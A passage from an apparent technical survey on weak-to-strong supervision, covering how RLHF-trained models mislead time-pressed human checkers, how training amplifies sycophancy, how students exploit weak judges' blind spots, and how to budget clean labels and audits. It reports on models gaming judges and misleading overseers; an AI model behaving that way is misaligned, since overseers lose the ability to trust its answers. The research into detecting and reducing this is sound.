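Human judges may have the same problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7B models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after the training than before it, although the work was hardly more often correct. Their approval rate for wrong answers about the passages rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

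These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They call their experimental evidence partial but think the bugs are enough to threaten the conclusions. The doubt extends to MisleadLM, the model from the original study that Qiu and colleagues used to test peer prediction. The experiments with automated judges are better evidence because they don't depend on this code.

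### How a slight preference for agreement grows

A judge's slight preference for answers that agree with the user can also do harm. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training enlarges this preference. As in the derivation of DPO, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. So when a user states a false belief, training makes the model more likely to agree if $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher on average for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user.

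Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the student initially agrees 20% of the time. The reward model gives every agreeing answer 0.5 points more than every correction. The table shows how often the student agrees after training with different penalties for drift.

| Strength of the drift penalty, $\beta$ | Student agrees |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
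| 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

If a student almost never agrees with the false belief, optimisation has little agreement to amplify, so knowing the answer firmly gives some protection. But agreement can increase even if the reward model doesn't prefer it on average. The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so under strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to make the student agree more often.

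Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user. They took factual questions, including some from TruthfulQA, and added a user's mistaken belief or objection to each. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections. On these prompts, selecting the highest-scoring answer from larger samples increased agreement and made answers less truthful, while on the rest it made them more truthful.

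In the theory, this bias comes from comparisons between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, whereas Olmo 3's sycophancy came from neutral pairs. People who label the data may prefer a supportive answer or share the user's misconception. A weak model trained on their choices could learn the same preference.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps agreement from increasing. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 points cancels the reward model's preference. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty would require a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and the student could learn to exploit that detector's mistakes too.

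### Errors in the supervisor's blind spots

Over-optimisation is most dangerous when the strong model's new errors fall where the weak model can't detect them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*. Their weak models labelled answers as harmless or harmful, and stronger models trained on these labels while also learning a conflicting goal, such as helpfulness. The conflict made the strong models misjudge some answers that they would otherwise have judged correctly. The *deception score* is the share of these new errors that fall on cases where the strong model was at least 75% confident in the correct label and the weak model wasn't.

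Such errors appeared in almost all the experiments, and the score rose as the gap between the models widened. Having the weak model train an intermediate model, which then trained the strong one, only partly reduced the problem. However, "deception" may be too strong a word for this result, because a wider gap leaves more cases that only the strong model can get right, so the score would tend to rise even if the new errors were randomly distributed. The experiments also concerned harmlessness, so they are only indirect evidence about truthfulness.

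Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for warning signs of such errors. They counted cases in which the student confidently preferred the wrong answer while the weak model was close to undecided. For instance, the student might assign a 30% probability to the better answer when the weak model assigns it 55%. They compared four combinations of SFT and reinforcement learning for training the two models on human preferences about safety and helpfulness.

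These errors were more strongly associated with the variance of the strong model's scores than with any other quantity studied, including how closely the two models' scores moved together. Variance is attractive as a warning sign because a developer can calculate it without correct labels. But it is only associated with the errors, and high variance doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

### Fixed pairs and live scores

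Training on fixed preference pairs limits how far the student can search for the judge's mistakes, because the judge never scores the student's new answers. The student can copy errors in the labels, but it gets no extra reward for finding others. If the judge scores new answers during training, the student is rewarded for any error the judge overrates as soon as it finds one.

Fixed pairs don't prevent over-optimisation, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the student's answers to reference answers. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. The experiment on bold headings suggests one reason is that DPO can push a small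 preference far beyond what the examples show.

Many developers also collect new pairs as training proceeds, so training can again find wrong answers that the judge accepts. Zhou's student trained on pairs, but the judge labelled new answers in each round. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. Asking the judge for comparisons instead of scores doesn't help by itself either. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions at a time during reinforcement learning, the student exploited the judge faster than when it assessed one solution alone.

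None of these experiments trained the same student both ways with the same weak judge and counted its true statements. Fixed pairs are probably safer, but nobody has measured by how much.

### What reduces the damage

Using several judges gives only limited protection. Zhou accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all accepted it. When the student was trained against a single judge, its wrong answers still passed this test 55% of the time in one run and 65% on average over three runs. Training against all three judges raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. It also led a fourth judge, not used in training, to accept more wrong answers. All the judges responded to how plausible an answer looked, so they often accepted the same wrong answers.

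Having the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the student's worked better. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but one that had to commit to its own answer first accepted 1.2%. A similar judge, which solved each problem without seeing the student's answer, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when it supplied the training reward. The student's accuracy stayed about the same, so this prevented inflation without teaching the student more.

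Having the judge answer first works least well when the judge is weak. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. The judge in the maths experiment solved 93% of the problems. On programming problems, answering first helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong.

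Penalising drift from the starting model is easier, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it worked much like stopping training early. For a given amount of drift, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting new labels during training could help more. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into $k$ stages, with new labels and a new judge at each stage, adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold reward. Going from 1 stage to 4 would therefore add as much as going from 4 to 16. The estimate is extrapolated from their curves and assumes that the new labels are correct. New labels from a weak model would correct errors that the judge made on unfamiliar answers, but not errors that the weak model makes consistently.

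A developer can also train the judge to resist misleading answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to school maths problems. A helpful version of a larger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, while an adversarial version learned to get incorrect ones accepted. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to mislead. People checking solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful version's more accurately as training went on, but the adversarial version's less accurately.

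Adding a critic, as Kenton and colleagues did, helps even when the judge stays the same. In preliminary tests, critics that did not train with the student gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, so the critic apparently has to adapt as the student does. Training the verifier required correct answers, while training the critic did not, so verifier training is harder to apply to factual questions whose answers are hard to check.

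## How should an oversight budget be divided between weak and strong supervision?

Correct labels would prevent many of the faults described so far, but experts and careful fact-checkers cost far more than a small model. A developer with a fixed budget can buy many weak labels, a few clean ones (labels known to be correct), or a mixture. The developer must also spend part of the budget on checking the weak model, because its labels alone don't show how often it is wrong.

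### When clean labels are worth the price

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested this choice on yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. A clean label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10, in hypothetical dollars. Qwen-1.5 0.5B supplied the weak labels. The student, Llama-3 8B, trained on weak labels first and then on clean ones. The table shows the best mixture for each budget, averaged over three tasks.

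| Budget | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

The smallest budgets buy too few clean labels to teach the student the task, so weak labels are the better purchase. A budget of $4,097 buys enough clean labels for the student to learn the task from them alone. At budgets in between, weak labels teach the student roughly what the task is, and clean labels then correct what it learned. At $257, 90% of the labels were weak, but about half the money went on clean labels because each costs ten times as much.

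Stronger students need fewer clean labels. On MMLU, 1,024 clean labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 elicited most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten, though its earlier training may have made this unusually easy. Clean labels therefore help most when the student is much stronger than its supervisor, which is the situation weak supervision is meant for. Better weak labels shift the balance toward weak supervision. When a 4B model supplied the weak labels, they were more useful alone, and mixing them with clean labels had less of an advantage.

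Accuracy also depends on how a developer uses the labels. With a $65 budget, putting two labelled examples in each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, even though their labels were weak. With $257, using the clean labels on the questions the student was least sure about raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain close to the noise.

The price of $0.10 excludes the correct labels used to train the weak model. Mallen and Belrose used 8,000 of them for each task, which would cost $8,000 at their own rates, almost twice the largest budget in the table. The omission doesn't invalidate the comparison, because they treat the small model as a stand-in for any cheap, unreliable labeller, but a developer who has to train a labeller must pay for those labels. They also used only yes-or-no tasks and did not test what it takes to reach 99% accuracy.

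Adding a second cheap source of labels doesn't replace clean labels. Somerstep and colleagues show that training on a mixture of two biased sources generally doesn't converge on the right answers, no matter how much data the developer buys.

### Buying more answers from a cheaper model

A developer with a fixed computing budget can also choose between more data from a weaker model and less data from a stronger one. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so one solution from a 27B model takes about as much computation as three from a 9B model. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B using equal amounts of computation. Both models generated solutions to competition maths problems, and the researchers discarded every solution with a wrong final answer.

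With the same amount of computation, the 9B model solved 11% more of the problems than Gemma2-27B and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. Gemma2-27B also learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own, with a relative advantage of 5.8%. The smaller model's advantage came from producing more solutions, since its solutions were worse training data when both models wrote the same number.

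The difference can be larger for commercial models. Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much per token as Gemini 1.5 Flash. One solution per problem from Pro covered 61% of the problems, while 35 from Flash covered 81%. Five solutions from Flash, at about a seventh of Pro's cost, covered 69% and produced better student models than Pro's did.

However, the smaller Gemma model more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this *false positive rate* was 7% higher than the larger model's on the competition problems and 2% higher on easier ones. They checked only 50 solutions per model by hand, though automatic ratings of 500 showed a similar trend. Students trained on the smaller model's solutions did not reason worse than the others.

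False positives matter more when training for factual accuracy than when training for a higher maths score. "The capital is Canberra, where parliament has met since 1901" names Australia's capital correctly but gives a false date. A filter that checks only the capital would keep the sentence as a chosen answer.

The filter relied on known correct answers, which a developer often doesn't have. Without it, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong. Using a language model as a judge reduced the share to about 25%, but students then did slightly better with the larger Gemma model's solutions. Flash's solutions remained better than Pro's. With no filter at all, five Flash solutions per problem produced better 7B and 9B students than 35 did, probably because the larger set contained more wrong answers. Buying more weak answers is therefore safest when a cheap, reliable test can remove the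 bad ones.

### Sending the hard cases to people

A developer can also have a weak model label every pair and pay people to review only the doubtful cases. Suppose the weak model labels 1,000 pairs and clean labels cost $5 each.

| Weak model's confidence | Pairs | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 800 | 40 |
| Unsure | 200 | 80 |

Sending people only the 200 pairs the weak model is unsure about costs $1,000 instead of $5,000 and reduces the error rate from 12% to 4%. But the weak model was confident in every label that is still wrong. These errors likely include popular misconceptions, which a student can most easily copy. A developer should therefore also send people a random sample of the confident cases.

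Miranda and colleagues applied routing to preference data in 2024 by training a model to predict which mix of human and model labels would produce the best reward model. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling e-commerce data with three options: accept a model's direct answer, have the model reason first, or ask a person. People's decisions then help improve the prompts and the router. The system treats those decisions as correct, although the paper acknowledges that people can disagree. On factual questions, a reviewer without good sources may share the model's misconception that the router was supposed to catch.

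Asking another model is cheaper but may add little information. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different names or prompts can be near copies of each other. The paper also cites a 2025 method by Jung and colleagues that passes a case to another judge when the current one isn't confident enough, with a guaranteed rate of agreement with people. That guarantee covers truth only if the people are right.

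Some methods use each clean label many times. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labelled a core set of preference pairs with the help of web search and language models. When a model labelled a new pair, it received up to eight examples from this set. Each label in the core set can therefore improve many others, or introduce errors into them if it is wrong.

The trust network that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained to select reliable weak labels works on a similar principle. It needs almost no extra compute because it uses internal states that the weak model produces anyway. The researchers also used each student as the next student's teacher, filtering the labels at every step. On chess puzzles, the final 14B student scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly. Training the networks required many puzzles with known solutions, and few factual subjects have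 as many questions with known answers.

### Two supervisors with the same error rate

Even an exact error rate would not tell a developer how much a weak author is worth, because a student copies only the errors it can reproduce. The simplest version of the theory by Li and Cai expresses this as a sum:

$$\text{student's error} = \text{its error with correct labels} + \text{supervisor's error that it can reproduce}$$

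The table uses it to break down their example of two situations with equally inaccurate supervisors. All errors are average squared differences from the truth.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' error that the student can reproduce | 1 | 4 |
| Supervisors' error that it can't reproduce | 4 | 1 |
| **Supervisors' total error** | **5** | **5** |
| Student's error with correct labels | 2 | 2 |
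| **Student's total error** | **3** | **6** |

The trained model does better than its supervisors in situation A and worse than them in situation B. A developer who compared only the supervisors' error rates would see no difference between the two situations.

The same unlabelled data can fit two different sets of true answers, as the other example showed, so we can't tell from such data, or from any number of trial students, how much to trust each supervisor. With one set, the best student comes from giving the first of two supervisors a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8, and with the other set the weights are reversed. Any method that uses such data to predict whether the student will beat its supervisor must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

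Clean labels can resolve this, and the number needed depends mainly on how many supervisors there are. If a developer has $m$ supervisors and $n$ clean labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{v\,(m-1)}{n}$$

where $v$ is an upper limit on the average squared size of the labels. For labels of 0 and 1, $v$ is at most 1, so 400 clean labels are enough to weight five supervisors with an expected extra squared error of no more than 0.01. Training a student from clean labels alone could take far more, because they would have to teach it the whole task.

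Weak supervisors lose this advantage as clean labels accumulate. For normally distributed data, Li and Cai put the turning point at about

$$n \approx \frac{\sigma^2(D-d)}{R}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the clean labels, $D$ is roughly how many separate things the student has to learn, $d$ is how many of those the choice of weights leaves open, and $R$ is the error that remains with the best weights. If $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $D = 1{,}000$, $d = 4$ and $R = 0.1$, weak supervision stops helping after about 2,500 clean labels. This fits the pattern Mallen and Belrose observed, but a developer can't use the formula to set a budget because $R$ is unknown in practice.

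All these results assume squared error and a student that is linear in the sense that training on the average of two sets of labels gives the average of the students trained on each set. That holds when training adjusts only a model's final layer in a standard way, but not when DPO adjusts all its weights. The experiments used only synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice. The advice to judge a weak author by the student it produces is the most likely to carry over. A developer could train trial students on data from several authors and compare the students' answers with clean labels.

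### What checking costs

Geng and colleagues report a cost of $10,000 for annotating the 271,000 Tülu 3 prompts with GPT-4o, or 3.7 cents a prompt. If a clean label costs $5, enough for a few minutes of a fact-checker's time, one clean label costs as much as GPT-4o's annotation of 135 prompts.

To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

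randomly chosen clean labels. The table assumes that 20% of the weak labels are wrong.

| What the developer wants to know | Clean labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate to within 5 points | 250 | $1,200 |
| Error rate to within 2 points | 1,540 | $7,700 |
| Error rate to within 1 point | 6,150 | $31,000 |
| Error rate to within 2 points in each of ten subjects | 15,400 | $77,000 |

Halving an audit's margin of error quadruples its cost. Auditing a dataset with a tenth as many prompts would cost almost the same, even though annotating it would cost only $1,000. Auditing also takes up a larger share of the budget when labels are cheaper. An audit to within 2 points accounts for 44% of the total cost when GPT-4o labels all 271,000 prompts, but would account for 88% if a small model labeled them for $1,000. The size rule from delta learning needs no labels, so with it auditing would be almost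 the entire cost of supervision.

A model could do some of the checking, with a few clean labels to correct its bias. Suppose the model marks 80% of 100,000 answers as true. On 500 answers with clean labels, it marks 82% as true when only 75% are. Subtracting those 7 points gives a corrected estimate that 73% of the 100,000 answers are true.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best of such corrections needs at least half as many clean labels as would be needed without the judge. The reduction depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts, each clean label can replace at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used without the judge. Suppose 90% of a student's answers are true, and the judge accepts 85% of the true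 ones and rejects 70% of the false ones. Then $\rho^2$ is about 0.17, so 100 clean labels can replace at most about 120 used without the judge.

This makes a strong student harder to check than a weak author. Dorner and colleagues' experiments showed savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A strong model may therefore reduce the cost of auditing a small labeller, but a small model can't much reduce the cost of auditing a strong student.

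A judge that agrees closely with people can still score models inaccurately. If it agrees with the truth 85% of the time, it can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points, and this bias can reverse a ranking. If a student corrects a mistake that the judge also makes, the judge marks the correction as an error, so a student that has become more truthful can receive a lower score.

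### What a random audit can miss

Suppose 271 of the 271,000 pairs, or 0.1%, repeat the same misconception. A random audit of 1,540 pairs would include one or two of them on average, with a 21% chance of including none. The developer would need about 3,000 clean labels, costing $15,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single wrong label would also look like an isolated slip rather than part of a pattern.

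Li and Cai find the same problem in their theory. If a group of questions makes up a share $p$ of the data, the probability that none of $n$ random clean labels come from it is $(1-p)^n$. When that happens, the developer learns nothing about the weak author's errors on those questions, and more unlabelled data can't provide that information.

Looking for suspected errors is much cheaper. A developer who suspects that the weak author treats every country's largest city as its capital can search the data for questions about capitals and check 40 of them for $200. The developer can't reliably estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, so a smaller random audit is still needed.

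Several methods aim to make these checks more efficient. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) separately estimates how often a judge accepts true answers and how often it accepts false ones, and allows these rates to differ between parts of the data. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing which items people should label. The best made estimates of agreement between the judge and people up to 41% more precise than random selection did. But a sample chosen to measure average agreement may not be good for finding rare errors.

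### Where to spend the money for truthfulness

Weak supervision is the best value where a mistake does little harm or a cheap test can detect it. For example, a weak model can write the false answers in preference pairs if the developer already has the true ones. Weak models can also supply pairs that mainly teach formatting or general skills.

Accuracy is less uniform when claims are checked against documents. VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Estimating its two error rates to within 2 points would take about 280 clean labels for accepted claims and 2,190 for rejected ones, so most of the checking budget should go to rejected claims.

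Factual preference labels are worth spending more on, because stronger labels on the same weak answers raised a student's TruthfulQA score by almost five points in the Tülu experiment. The table shows one way to spend about $20,000, assuming that a fifth of the 271,000 prompts are factual and that the size rule is good enough for the rest.

| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o labels for 54,000 factual prompts | $2,000 |
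| Random audit of 680 factual pairs, to within 3 points | $3,400 |
| 1,000 clean labels where the weak author and the student disagree | $5,000 |
| 1,000 clean labels on common misconceptions and specialised subjects | $5,000 |
| 900 clean labels on the student's answers, half from before training and half from after | $4,500 |

Nobody has tested this division, and different prices would change it. Half the money goes to cases where clean labels are most likely to change what the student learns. Disagreements are worth checking because either model could be right. Misconceptions need a separate allowance because the weak author and the student may share them. The final 900 labels would be enough to detect a change of about 5 points in the student's error rate, but not a smaller one.

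Tests of general traits can be cheaper because they can reuse questions with known answers. Before training, the developer should test both the model that writes the chosen answers and the one that writes the rejected answers. Useful measures include how often each model gives up a correct answer under pressure, repeats popular misconceptions, guesses instead of admitting ignorance, or says "I don't know" when it could answer. The contrast between the two models' rates matters as well as the rates themselves, as the sycophancy experiments on Olmo 3 showed. Measuring that contrast takes many conversations when one rate is very low. Qwen3-0.6B gave in to only 0.6% of objections, so a test with 200 conversations has about a 30% chance of recording no cases, which would make the ratio between the two rates impossible to calculate.

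After training, the developer should repeat these tests on the student and compare the new results with the old ones. Single questions aren't enough because they can't reveal sycophantic agreement.

A short trial run can't replace the final tests. In the Olmo 3 experiments, sycophantic agreement barely rose after training on 10,000 pairs and became pronounced only with many more. A developer who tested only a model from a short trial run would probably have approved the data.
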